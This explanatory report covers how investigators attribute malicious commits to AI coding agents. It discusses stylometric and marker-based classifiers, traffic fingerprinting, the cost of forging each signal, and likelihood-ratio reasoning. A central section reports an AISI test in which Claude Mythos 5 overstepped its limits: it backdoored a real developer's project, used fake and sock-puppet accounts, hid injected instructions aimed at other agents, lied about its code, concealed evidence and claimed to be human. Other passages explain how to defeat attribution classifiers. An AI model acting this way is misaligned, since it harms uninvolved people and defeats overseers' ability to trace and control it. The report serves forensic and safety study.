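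Conversely, the human label can cover unmarked agent work. Horikawa and colleagues left out OpenAI's Codex because their rules could not identify its commits, so some of those commits may be among the human examples. A detector trained on such data learns to treat some agents' habits as human, and when it correctly flags a mislabelled commit, that counts as a false alarm in testing. They could not say whether the labelling errors made their detectors look better or worse than they are.

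## Identifying which coding agent wrote it

An investigator who believes an agent wrote a malicious change can try to identify the product, the model or the instance. A product such as Claude Code can run different models, and an instance is a single session of the product, started by one operator on one task. Finding the culprit requires identifying the instance, but most research on real repositories identifies only the product.

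### Marks that name an agent

An investigator should look for explicit marks of authorship before analysing style. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) describes these marks in AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code.

| Mark | Example | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own bot accounts | Product |
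| Committer name | "cursoragent" appears on 92.5% of Cursor's pull requests | Product |
| Trailer | Claude Code adds a co-author line by default | Product, and the model if the line names it |
| Template text | Devin's descriptions can include a "Link to Devin run" heading | Product |
| Session link | The description links to the run that produced the change | Product and instance |
| Branch name | The name of the branch contains the name of a tool | Product, but only weakly |

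A tool's name in a branch name is weak evidence of who wrote the code, because it may describe the work rather than its author. After Ghaleb deleted every mark that explicitly identified an agent, 5.9% of Claude Code's pull requests still contained a tool's name, in branch names and in code identifiers such as "createClaudeSession". Such names could appear in any project that builds on Claude, whoever writes the code.

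A pull request can also carry marks of more than one agent. Eleven of Cursor's 1,540 pull requests had a Claude Code trailer, probably because the developer had used both tools. Even among 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labels as human, 334 (5.0%) disclosed the use of an AI tool.

### Habits of five products

If there are no marks, the investigator has to rely on the agent's habits. In January 2026, Ghaleb trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests by the same five products. It used 41 measurements of each pull request, covering the commit messages, title, description, changed files, added code and submission time. The classifier, XGBoost, builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors made by earlier ones. On pull requests not used in training, it reached an F1 of 97.2%.

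The classifier's weighted F1 score weights each product by its share of the data, and Codex wrote 64.9% of the pull requests. Labelling every pull request as Codex would score 51% on this measure. Macro F1, which counts all five products equally, works out at about 89%. The classifier did worst on Claude Code, which had only 458 pull requests. It correctly identified 57% of these and misattributed 137 of the rest to Devin.

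The mix of products has changed since then. In the commits that Horikawa and colleagues collected up to August 2026, which exclude Codex, Claude Code accounted for 83% of the agents' work. If the classifier still recognised 57% of Claude Code's work, it would be right at most 64% of the time on that mix, even with no mistakes about other agents. Retraining should help, because 458 examples are very few.

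For *AgenTag*, published in August 2026, Ghaleb measured the products' habits again after removing the open marks:

| Product | Typical habits |
|---|---|
| Codex | Short titles, descriptions and commit messages (median message 35 characters) |
| Copilot | Opens 97% of pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan"; links the resolved issue in 84%; writes long descriptions |
| Devin | Writes long commit messages; 46% of its commits use conventional prefixes such as "feat:" |
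| Cursor | Writes plain descriptions with few bullet points; 28% have headings |
| Claude Code | Writes long, structured commit messages (median 231 characters), with a summary line and bullet points in 74% of pull requests; comments its code densely |

A reviewer can check these habits by eye, but the table compares the agents only with each other. A backdoor titled "update test data" looks more like Codex's work than Claude Code's, but many human developers write titles like that too.

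Vendors can change these patterns with an update. Ghaleb expects Copilot's "Initial plan" commit to be specific to certain versions, and the phrase became much rarer in Copilot's merged commits in the spring of 2026.

### How a trailer can pass for a writing style

Ghaleb's two studies disagree about Codex, whose commit messages are unusually short. In January, Ghaleb found that the share of multi-line commit messages was by far the best feature for separating Codex from the other agents, and concluded that Codex wrote unusually detailed messages. But the importance score showed only that the feature was useful, which can happen because an agent scores low on it.

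The measurement was also misleading because the January study had left the trailers in the text. If an agent writes the one-line message "Fix login timeout" and its software adds a blank line and a co-author trailer, a program that counts lines finds three and records a multi-line message. When Ghaleb removed the marks, the average share of multi-line commits fell from 55% to 2% for Copilot and from 84% to 28% for Devin. Claude Code was the agent that really wrote multi-line messages.

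The January classifier may therefore have recognised Codex partly because Codex's commit messages lacked the trailers that other products append. That difference would disappear as soon as users turned the trailers off. To measure an agent's habits properly, researchers have to remove such marks before counting anything, including lines and characters.

### Comparing a pull request with each agent's average

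AgenTag works on the marker-free text. A small language model called a sentence encoder converts each pull request's title, description and combined commit messages into 384 numbers each, with similar texts getting similar numbers. Adding 41 measurements like those in the January study brings the total to 1,193 numbers per pull request. A neural network condenses these to 128, which are the coordinates of a point in space. Training moves points for the same agent's pull requests closer together and points for different agents further apart.

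AgenTag then averages the points for each agent to get its centroid. It compares a new pull request, z, with each centroid, c, using the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (z · c) / (|z| |c|)

AgenTag attributes a pull request to the agent with the most similar centroid. In a two-dimensional example, suppose one agent's centroid lies at 20 degrees and another's at 100. A pull request at 35 degrees has cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.42 to them, so AgenTag would choose the first agent. A pull request at 60 degrees has a similarity of 0.77 to both. If the threshold for a match were 0.8, AgenTag would report that the agent is unfamiliar.

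On the natural mix of products, AgenTag reached a weighted F1 of 0.957 and a macro F1 of 0.840. It scored 0.98 for both Codex and Copilot, 0.78 for Cursor and only 0.56 for Claude Code. XGBoost, using just the 41 measurements, did about as well, with a weighted F1 of 0.954 and a macro F1 of 0.854. AgenTag, the more elaborate method, therefore has no clear advantage when the culprit is one of the five known agents, but it does have the advantage of being able to reject an unknown agent or add a new one.

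Nearly all the useful information came from the text of the descriptions and commit messages. On a more balanced sample, this text alone gave a weighted F1 of 0.890, while the added code alone gave 0.589. Adding the code to the text and the measurements changed the score from 0.909 to 0.907. Ghaleb tried three encoders for the code, as well as simple counts of features such as comments and functions, and none helped much.

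The AgenTag experiment doesn't quite establish Ghaleb's conclusion that the agents' code is inherently less distinctive than their descriptions of it. AgenTag used pretrained code encoders without fine-tuning them for this task, and gave them at most the first 4,000 characters of added code. Classifiers trained specifically on code do much better, though on easier material.

### Removing the marks in stages

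To measure how much the marks contribute, Ghaleb removed all of them from the text and then restored them in stages. This test used only the descriptions and commit messages, so the scores in the first column are slightly lower than those above. The middle columns show how much each stage added, and the last column gives the score on the original text.

| Agent | No marks | Added by tool names | Added by templates and links | Added by trailers | All marks |
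|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.983 | +0.001 | +0.004 | +0.004 | 0.992 |
| Copilot | 0.971 | +0.002 | +0.002 | +0.010 | 0.985 |
| Devin | 0.878 | +0.005 | +0.036 | +0.026 | 0.945 |
| Cursor | 0.739 | +0.027 | +0.034 | +0.032 | 0.832 |
| Claude Code | 0.446 | +0.021 | +0.036 | +0.214 | 0.717 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.947 | +0.004 | +0.010 | +0.012 | 0.973 |
| Macro F1 | 0.803 | +0.012 | +0.022 | +0.057 | 0.894 |

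Removing every mark lowers Codex's score by only 0.009 and Copilot's by 0.014, so deleting the marks would do little to disguise either agent. Claude Code's score drops from 0.717 to 0.446, mostly because the trailers are gone.

The higher score for Claude Code is also partly circular, because the classifier can see the text used to label the data. Claude Code works under developers' accounts, so AIDev identified its pull requests by searching for its trailer. All 458 contain the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude", compared with 0.2% of the other agents' pull requests. Searching for this line alone would score about 0.93, well above AgenTag's 0.717. An investigator therefore needs a classifier only when the trailer is missing, and the relevant score is then 0.446, or 0.56 with the 41 measurements added.

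### New projects, later months and unknown agents

Ordinary cross-validation lets a classifier train and test on pull requests from the same project. When Ghaleb kept the projects separate, AgenTag's macro F1 on the text fell from 0.805 to 0.738. When Ghaleb instead trained AgenTag on the earliest 70% of the pull requests and tested it on the latest 30%, its macro F1 was 0.749, and its score for Claude Code was 0.43. The dataset covers only about seven months, up to July 2025, and all five products have had more than a year to change since then.

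An ordinary classifier assigns every pull request to one of the agents it was trained on, even when a different agent wrote it. Ghaleb tested whether AgenTag can recognise an unfamiliar agent by leaving each agent out of training in turn. AgenTag separated known agents' pull requests from those of the omitted agent with a mean AUC of 0.837. Devin was easiest to recognise as unfamiliar, at 0.906, while Codex, Copilot and Claude Code scored about 0.80 to 0.82. Ghaleb recommends using an unfamiliar-agent flag to send a pull request for review, not to decide who wrote it.

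AgenTag can also add a new agent from ten labelled pull requests by averaging their points into a new centroid. An investigator who suspected a little-known agent could produce the examples by running it on similar tasks. The results would be rough. After one of the five agents was added this way, macro F1 across all five was 0.674, and the new agent's own score was 0.551.

### Identifying the model from its code

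AIDev records which product produced each pull request but not which model the product used, so AgenTag can't separate the product's effects from the model's. The "Initial plan" commit probably comes from the software around Copilot's model and might well still appear if the model changed. Other researchers have tried to identify models directly by asking each one to write complete programs.

Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, gave 4,000 programming tasks to eight models and collected 32,000 C programs. They trained a classifier based on CodeT5+, a language model for code. It identified the correct model among five from different companies 95.4% of the time, and it distinguished two closely related OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, 97.6% of the time. Much of the evidence was in the comments, and removing them lowered a simpler classifier's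 five-way accuracy from 92.7% to 85.5%.

Attribution becomes less accurate as the number of candidate models grows. Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, used 50,000 programs by 20 models. Their best classifiers were right about 96% of the time with five OpenAI models, 94% with ten models from various companies, and 86% to 88% with all 20. With 20 candidates, accuracy was still about 84% after a tool had shortened the names of variables and functions, so the classifier had learned more than naming habits. In a check with five candidates, accuracy fell by only one or two percentage points on new programs for unfamiliar tasks.

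Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Fingerprints*, tried to separate a model's style from the demands of the task. Their method first represents a program as a list of numbers, h. It then learns which part, h_task, is common to different models' solutions of the same problem, and subtracts it:

h_style = h − h_task

The classifier uses only what remains after the subtraction. On 91,804 contest solutions written by four models, it reached an F1 of 0.93 without comments and 0.98 with them. The subtraction raised accuracy on Java programs only slightly, from 92.7% to 93.2%. When the classifier was trained only on other languages and tested on Python, its F1 was 0.70 without comments and 0.93 with them. A model's commenting style seems to carry over between languages better than its coding style.

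*GoCoMA* (2026) combines the style of the source code with an image made from the compiled program. It reports better results than methods that use either one alone. This approach may be hard to apply to a commit, because a few changed lines often won't compile by themselves.

Results are much worse on more varied code. Orel and colleagues also used classifiers to sort the code from their 77 models into 11 families, such as OpenAI's models or Google's Gemini, with human code as a twelfth category. The best classifier had a macro F1 of 0.33, compared with 0.06 for random guessing. It correctly identified 81% of the samples from OpenAI, but that family contained only two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. It correctly identified 18% of Gemini's samples and misclassified many of the others as Gemma, another family of Google models. It also classified 48% of the code from StarCoder, an open model,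 as human-written.

Classifiers did even worse on models that were not in their training data. Macro F1, averaged over all the classifiers, was 0.149 for models in the training data and 0.046 for other models from the same families. These averages understate what the best method can do, because some of the classifiers were simple and barely beat guessing. But the drop suggests that models in the same family do not reliably share a style.

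### Why laboratory accuracy is higher than field accuracy

In all the studies with accuracies above 90%, the classifier chose from a short list that always included the right model. An investigator rarely has such a list, because the agent may have used a model that came out last week or one that its operator had modified.

The laboratory programs are also complete, unedited model output, whereas a commit has to fit the code around it, and a developer's edits or an instruction file can change its style further. Small changes also give a model fewer stylistic choices. Guo and colleagues found that easy problems were often harder to attribute than difficult ones, probably because most models give the same standard solution to an easy problem.

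Comments are another reason for the difference. They provide some of the best evidence in the laboratory, but a malicious change may add no comments, and anyone can delete them without affecting what the code does.

The pull-request studies avoid some of these problems because they use real projects, but their examples come from openly identifiable agents. The model studies did not involve agents working in repositories, so their results don't show how accurately an investigator could identify the model inside an agent from a real pull request. The figures of 95% or more are best read as evidence that models have different styles, not as the probability that a particular attribution is correct.

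### Evidence from network traffic

An agent also leaves traces on the network while it works. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, identified agents from encrypted traffic without reading its contents. A web search, a call to an outside tool and a long written answer each produce a different pattern of data and pauses. The researchers trained a neural network on the number of packets and the amount of data in each short slice of time. The model distinguished 50 agents with a macro F1 of 0.866.

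The 50 agents were specialised assistants for many kinds of work, so the result may not hold for several coding agents that perform similar tasks. More importantly, someone has to record the traffic between the user and the agent while the agent is running, because nobody can recover it from a commit weeks later. A company that had kept detailed records of its own network could perhaps use them to check whether a certain agent was active on a certain machine at a certain time, which a match in style cannot show.

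### Why instances of one model share a style

Human programmers have different habits because each has learned and practised separately, but two instances of the same model have the same parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Starting a new session does not normally change them. Instances running in the same product also receive the same built-in instructions.

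A likelihood ratio makes the consequence clear. Let θ be the model's parameters and x everything the instance receives, including the product's instructions, the operator's request and the files it reads. The probability that the instance writes the code c is P(c | x, θ). For instances A and B of the same model,

likelihood ratio = P(c | x_A, θ) / P(c | x_B, θ)

If A and B received the same input, the ratio is exactly 1, so the code is no evidence of which one wrote it. A better classifier wouldn't help, because there is no difference to learn.

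The two instances would still write somewhat different programs, because models generate text partly at random. Tihanyi and colleagues gave every task to each model ten times. One of their measures scored how similarly data moved through two programs, on a scale from 0 to 1. For three models, the similarity averaged 0.40 between programs by the same model and 0.19 between programs by different models. Separate runs of a model therefore share a recognisable style. But an investigator couldn't use the random differences to identify the same operator's other work, because those differences change with each run.

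If instances of an agent receive different inputs, their code may contain evidence of those inputs. Suppose an operator's private instruction file tells the agent to begin every function name with "zq_". Finding that prefix in a malicious change would be good evidence that the agent had received the same instruction. The prefix would link the change to the instruction file and the people who had access to it, not to any trait of the instance. If the file were in a public repository, anyone could have given it to their own agent.

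Without such a clue, even a perfect identification of the product and model leaves many suspects. Suppose 10,000 instances of one model were running in the same product when one of them made the malicious change. If nothing else distinguishes them, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the culprit. If that product accounts for 40% of all agent sessions, a match gives a likelihood ratio of only 2.5 for a suspect known to have used it, compared with a random session.

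A rare agent would narrow the search much more. If only one session in 1,000 used it, identifying it with certainty would give a likelihood ratio of 1,000. The modules shared by Duqu and Stuxnet were such good evidence because they were rare. But a classifier is least likely to have seen a rare or privately built agent in training.

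## How easily each signal can be forged

Nearly all the measurements of working hours, style and tooling come from people and agents who, unlike a saboteur, had no reason to mislead an investigator. State-backed intruders have already tried to mislead investigators.

### A forged header at the Winter Olympics

In February 2018, malware later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Wi-Fi, website and other systems of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony. Security firms soon found resemblances to the tools of North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups. One looked almost conclusive, a match between the Rich header in the component that wiped data and the one in older malware by Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. The Rich header is a hidden block that Microsoft's build tools insert into Windows programs, and it lists the tools that produced the program.

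Kaspersky's *The Devil's in the Rich Header* (2018) compared the header with the rest of the file. The header indicated a 1990s compiler, but the program contained code that only a much later version would have inserted. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus malware. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this attack and several others.

The forger had chosen a signal that few analysts would expect anyone to fake, which made it more convincing than, say, a comment in Korean. But the header didn't match the rest of the file, a mismatch the forger would have avoided by actually using the old compiler. Exposing the forgery removed a piece of evidence against Lazarus, but investigators still needed other evidence to identify the attackers.

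### Experiments on imitating a programmer

In *Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style* (2018), Simko, Zettlemoyer and Kohno asked C and C++ programmers to rework one person's code so that a classifier would attribute it to someone else. They found that people with no expertise in stylometry could defeat a leading classifier of the time.

*Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019) describes a program that rewrites code in small steps without changing its behaviour, such as replacing one kind of loop with another, and searches for a combination that changes an authorship classifier's output. On code by 204 programmers, it cut the accuracy of two attribution methods from over 88% to 1%. It could also steer the classifier towards a chosen programmer. The search requires querying the classifier, so a forger who does not know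 which one the investigator will use may do worse.

Even moderate success at imitation makes a match much less informative. A match in the test by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had a likelihood ratio of about 5.6. If a stranger imitating the programmer could get half of their own files to match, the ratio would fall to 2.

Crude disguises work less well, at least on complete programs written by language models. Tihanyi and colleagues shortened the names in such programs, and Bisztray and colleagues removed the comments, but classifiers still identified the right model most of the time. Neither group tried to imitate a particular author. The code in real commits often contains little style to disguise.

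Framing an agent is easier than framing a person, because a forger can use the agent itself. Anyone who wants a backdoor to look like Claude Code's work can ask Claude Code to write most of the change and add the malicious lines by hand. A classifier that attributed the change to Claude Code would be right about most of the code, but the result would not show who was responsible for the backdoor. To imitate a maintainer's style, a forger has to work from samples, although open-source maintainers have usually published plenty.

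### What each signal costs to fake

This table lists the signals roughly from easiest to hardest for a person to fake. The order is a judgement, since the experiments cover only a few of them.

| Signal | Cost to fake | What an agent finds easier than a person | Record that could expose the forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's name, email address and trailers | Almost nothing | Nothing | Platform record of the account that uploaded the commit; a missing signature |
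| Date and time zone of one commit | Almost nothing | Nothing | Upload time; parent commits |
| Message style | Very low | Dropping its usual habits on request and copying examples | Archived originals of edited posts; other writing from the same account |
| Dates across a long history | Low | Keeping thousands of invented dates consistent | Upload times; copies that others downloaded earlier |
| Code style | Low for a few lines, higher for a whole program | Rewriting the same code many times | Earlier drafts; session transcript |
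| New account with an invented persona | Low to moderate | Playing several people at once | Platform's sign-up and connection records |
| Working hours kept up for weeks | High | Waiting | Logs of when the model ran |
| Somebody else's account | High, because the forger needs their login | Little | Login records; the owner's own devices |
| Signed commit from a vendor's agent | Very high | Nothing | Vendor's session logs |

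**Dates and time zones.** Changing the dates of a single commit takes almost no effort, but keeping a whole false working day consistent with the platform's records is harder. Suppose a developer works from 14:00 to 22:00 UTC and dates the commits 13 hours earlier, to make them fall between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. in Shanghai. If the developer uploads each commit when it is finished, the platform will record uploads between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Shanghai time. Each commit would still be older than its upload, as it must be, but a 13-hour gap every day would be hard to explain. Odd dates can also have innocent causes, as the XZ debate shows.

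**Working hours.** To fake working hours, a person has to be awake during them or automate the work. An agent can wait with almost no effort. If it made one commit a day for six days, spread evenly over the same five-hour window, the expected value of R in the Rayleigh test would be about 0.93 and p would be about 0.006. Six days would therefore be enough to give the account a statistically significant daily rhythm that didn't reflect any person's working hours. If the agent worked through the night and only uploaded during the window, the vendor's records of when the model ran would show this, but an investigator outside the company rarely sees them.

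**Message style.** An operator can tell an agent in one sentence to write short commit messages. A person can fake an agent's verbose style just as easily by having a chatbot write the message. The message is therefore one of the easiest parts of a commit to forge, even though it is the most informative part for spotting agents.

Anyone who can delete a commit trailer naming an AI tool can also add one to code they wrote themselves, but forging a signed Copilot commit would require GitHub's signing key. A person could avoid needing the key by getting Copilot to write the malicious change, but GitHub would then have a record of who assigned the task.

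**Accounts.** Jia Tan spent more than two years building a reputation in XZ Utils. An agent could maintain many more such identities at once than a team of people could. Creating the accounts can still be an obstacle. In simulated tests by AISI, some runs of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 gave up on an attack because they couldn't obtain an email address or pass GitHub's sign-up checks.

### The AISI incident of July 2026

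In AISI's best-known incident, Mythos 5 got past those checks on the real internet and forged several of the signals in the table in a single run.

AISI was comparing two simulated company networks that it uses to test how well models carry out cyberattacks. An agent has to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag". Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In the two most serious runs, according to Gooding, the instructions also mistakenly prohibited the intended way into the network. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that this made it very difficult, if not impossible, to succeed within the rules.

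The worst run lasted 34.5 hours, and The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes the agent's reasoning as "wrong at every link". The agent searched the internet for words connected with the exercise and found a GitHub repository whose name happened to match. This led it to a second developer, whose email domain appeared among the addresses that machines in the test network had looked up. Neither developer had anything to do with AISI. The agent decided to put a backdoor in the second developer's software and wait for an automatic update to carry it into the test network.

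Before it opened a pull request, the agent studied timestamps in the commit history to estimate when its target would be online. Investigators use the same timestamps to locate intruders. The agent created a GitHub account through an anonymising service and submitted a working bug fix containing hidden malware designed not to run during the project's automated tests. It then wrote to both developers under invented names and sent five file transfers, two of which carried malicious code. Gooding notes that AISI couldn't establish whether anyone had opened them.

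The agent aimed some of its deception at other AI agents. In an issue on another of the developer's projects, it hid instructions telling coding agents to download and run a script. It also posted a message, made to look like a bot's, in which it told the next agent that the pull request had been approved and was waiting to be merged (Willison, 2026, describing a diagram in AISI's technical report).

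A bystander, University of Texas at Dallas student Sinan Can Demir, spoiled the plan by publicly warning the maintainer that the pull request contained malware. The agent replied, "Nothing in my PR downloads or executes anything." It then posted from a second account, posing as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. According to the summary of its reasoning that Willison reproduces, the agent planned to make this comment seem independent by delaying it: "I'll time it to post a few minutes after my rebuttal." The first account thanked the second for its verification.

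Li linked Moltbook accounts partly because they commented on the same posts within seconds of each other. A test for such short gaps would probably have missed these two accounts, because the agent anticipated this and left a longer gap.

The agent also edited its earlier posts and force-pushed a rewritten branch to hide the malicious code, although a platform can often still supply the old commits. It replaced the malware twice after people objected to earlier versions, and once claimed that the code was accidentally left over from private testing. According to AISI, it considered starting again under a new identity.

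After both accounts had replied, Demir began to doubt his own conclusion, not realising that he was arguing with an AI agent, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help assess it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

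AISI learned of the attack separately on the morning of 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* points out that the traffic looked strange because the agents already had ordinary internet access. Staff soon found the pull request and stopped every run within an hour. They then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two.

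Reading and running the code was enough to expose the malware, but not to reveal that an agent was behind it. Anyone investigating from GitHub alone would have seen two accounts with human-sounding names, a useful bug fix and an argument typical of open-source projects. Style might have raised suspicion, though it didn't for Demir. AISI could identify the model and the run because it had the network logs and the transcripts. Outsiders now have less to examine than they did in July, because GitHub and AISI have removed what the agent left behind.

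Even a correct link between an account and an agent may not identify a single session. In another run, an agent left the login key for its GitHub account in a public file. Agents in separate runs found the key, took control of the account and left each other instructions in a shared repository. The account's commit times and writing style therefore came from several sessions. When GitHub suspended the account, Mythos 5 appealed and claimed to be human.

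### What the agent believed

Whether this was deliberate deception depends partly on whether the agent knew its targets were real. In its reasoning, it often called them "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. In August, AISI said its evidence on this point was mixed.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, software periodically replaces an agent's full history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change and added evidence that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. They then let the model continue in a simulation without real internet access. In separate trials, they stopped the model and asked it about the maintainer.

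With about four edits, Mythos 5 would more often than not answer that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every trial, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 trials.

The model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were poor. Ninety per cent of its answers cited a file of instructions for Claude Code in the repository, but many human developers keep such files. Twelve per cent cited the year, 2026, which was the actual year. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, but they didn't have enough information about its training to test this.

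Anthropic also replayed the run, and its results differ from AISI's mainly in replays from early points. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a summary of the company's assessment, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these early replays. That fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. In replays from later points, similar information raised the share in which the model stopped only from 2% to 5%. AISI's experiment also started late, when the agent was about to submit the malicious code. Both sets of results are therefore consistent with such information often preventing an attack before it starts, but seldom stopping one already under way.

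An investigator with a transcript should treat the agent's claims about its targets cautiously. If a model tends to call people simulated whenever that helps it finish the task, the claim is likely to appear whether or not the model has good reason to believe it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Correct answers under questioning don't prove that the model was lying during the attack, because it may not have applied the same knowledge while working. It is still unclear what, if anything, the agent believed about the people it was writing to.

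Across 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four other models did so in at most 1%. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 54 of its 200 runs, so forged identities can be much more common than attempts to deliver malicious code. These rates may not carry over to ordinary use, because GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its tools were returning invented results, and the newer Anthropic models, which attacked least, were also more likely to suspect a test of their alignment.

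### People who pass as bots

A human attacker can also pose as a bot. This is useful cover because projects constantly receive small, routine commits from bots that update dependencies or build files, and tired reviewers tend to approve them with little scrutiny.

The attack on GitHub build components that Unit 42 traced back to November 2024 included this kind of disguise. In March 2025, the attacker modified tj-actions/changed-files, a component used by more than 23,000 repositories, to expose secret keys. The malicious commit falsely carried the name of Renovate, a widely used bot that updates dependencies, and had no valid signature. The attacker had gained access with a stolen key belonging to the project's own bot. The name on the commit and the account used for access therefore pointed to two different bots, neither of which had initiated the attack.

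In the Cline case, the attacker's account was named glthub-actions, one letter away from github-actions, the name GitHub uses for its build automation. Someone skimming a list of events could easily miss the difference, but an archive that records exact account names would expose it at once.

A larger campaign hit 5,561 repositories in six hours with malicious changes styled as routine bot maintenance, according to randomchaos' *Malicious commits breached 5,561 repositories*, a commentary rather than an incident report. It says nobody had confirmed whether the commits came from a real bot account, a stolen one or a false name. It attributes the breach to repositories trusting the author's name, but a false name alone doesn't let anyone upload to somebody else's repository. The attacker must also have had working credentials, found another weakness or persuaded people to accept the changes.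 The first thing to check would be the platform's record of who uploaded each commit.

All these disguises seem intended to get a change past reviewers or to delay suspicion. None was clearly meant to make investigators blame an AI company or its agent. That would be a natural next step, since "the AI did it" is now a believable excuse. An attacker could add a Claude trailer to a commit, or describe an account as an autonomous agent, as hackerbot-claw did. Such a description is weak evidence that no person was involved, because a person can write it as easily as an agent can.

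### How forgery limits the strength of evidence

The possibility of forgery puts a ceiling on the likelihood ratio, however accurate the test is. Let g be the probability of finding the signal if the suspect is guilty. If the suspect is innocent, the signal may still appear by accident, with probability a, or because someone forged it, with probability f. When it is rare for both to happen at once,

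likelihood ratio ≈ g / (a + f)

Suppose a style match would appear in 90% of cases where the suspect is guilty and, by accident, in 1% of cases where the suspect is innocent. Without forgery, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90. If there is also a 20% chance that someone would have forged the match, the ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.21, or about 4.3. The last column below shows how this affects the probability of guilt for a suspect who started at 1 in 100.

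| Chance of forgery | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt after a match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 82 | 45% |
| 1% | 45 | 31% |
| 5% | 15 | 13% |
| 20% | 4.3 | 4% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2% |

Making the signal harder to forge would raise the ratio far more than improving the classifier. At a 20% chance of forgery, a classifier that never produced an accidental match would raise the ratio only from 4.3 to 4.5. Cutting the chance of forgery to 1% would raise it to 45, even with the old classifier.

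The chance that someone would forge evidence against a particular suspect limits how strong that evidence can be. Suppose half of all saboteurs would plant a style match. If they chose their victim at random from 50 contributors, each contributor would have a 1% chance of being framed, and a match would still be fairly strong evidence. If 40% of those forgers would choose the same obvious scapegoat, that suspect's chance of being framed would be 20%. The limit is therefore lowest for suspects whom everyone already has in mind, such as Lazarus in 2018 or a popular coding agent today. Evidence against an obscure contributor is harder to dismiss as a frame-up, unless the forger had a personal reason to choose them.

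Adding more signals doesn't raise the cap if the same forger could have planted them all. Suppose an investigator finds a matching message style, time zone and trailer, each with a likelihood ratio of 90 before allowing for forgery. Multiplying them gives 729,000. But if there is a 20% chance that someone forged all three, the combined ratio is about 0.9³ / 0.2, or 3.6. That is slightly lower than the ratio for one signal, because a guilty suspect is less likely to leave all three than to leave one.

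A record outside the forger's control can add much more. Suppose a login record also points to the suspect, with the same 90% and 1% figures but only a 0.1% chance of forgery. Its ratio is about 82. If it is independent of the style match, the two together have a ratio of about 350 and raise the suspect's probability of guilt from 1% to 78%. If someone could have stolen the suspect's login, the chance of forgery is higher and the record is weaker evidence.

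Forgery also weakens the evidence from a missing signal, because a guilty suspect who knows about the test may hide the signal. Suppose a guilty suspect normally leaves a signal 90% of the time and an innocent one shows it 21% of the time. Its absence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.79, or about 0.13, which counts strongly in the suspect's favour. If hiding reduces the guilty suspect's rate to 30%, the ratio rises to about 0.89, and the signal's absence is almost no evidence of innocence.

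## Tracing the change to a session, an operator and a cause

Style and timing can suggest that an agent wrote a change, but thousands of customers may be running the same agent. To find the run that made the change, an investigator has to follow identifiers, such as account names, login keys, network addresses and commit hashes, from one organisation's records to another's.

### From a commit to a session

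Suppose the backdoor commit, titled "update test data", reached GitHub at 14:03:22 UTC. GitHub records which account uploaded it, and may also record which login key and network address were used. If the address belongs to a cloud company, that company's billing records show who was renting the machine. If the change looks like an agent's work, the company that runs the model can search its logs for a session in which an agent was working on the repository at that time.

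The time alone would not be enough. If one provider's agents upload a million commits a day, about 12 arrive every second. The repository's name would usually narrow these down to one.

The commit's hash is even better evidence. When an agent makes a commit, Git normally prints at least the first seven characters of the new hash, and the agent's software records that output in the transcript. There are about 268 million possible seven-character hashes, so a chance match with a particular session is very unlikely. However, anyone can copy a hash from the repository into a fake transcript later, so a transcript that the provider stored at the time is much stronger evidence than a file from a suspect's laptop.

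| Record | Who holds it | What it can connect |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads, logins and login keys | Code host, such as GitHub | The change to an account and a network address |
| Server rentals and address assignments | Cloud company or internet provider | The address to a customer |
| Prompts, replies, sign-up and payment details | Model provider | The session to an account, and perhaps to a person |
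| Local transcript, files and command history | Operator or their employer | The session to the exact commands |
| Connections to the model provider | Operator's employer, if it keeps network logs | A machine to the times of a session |

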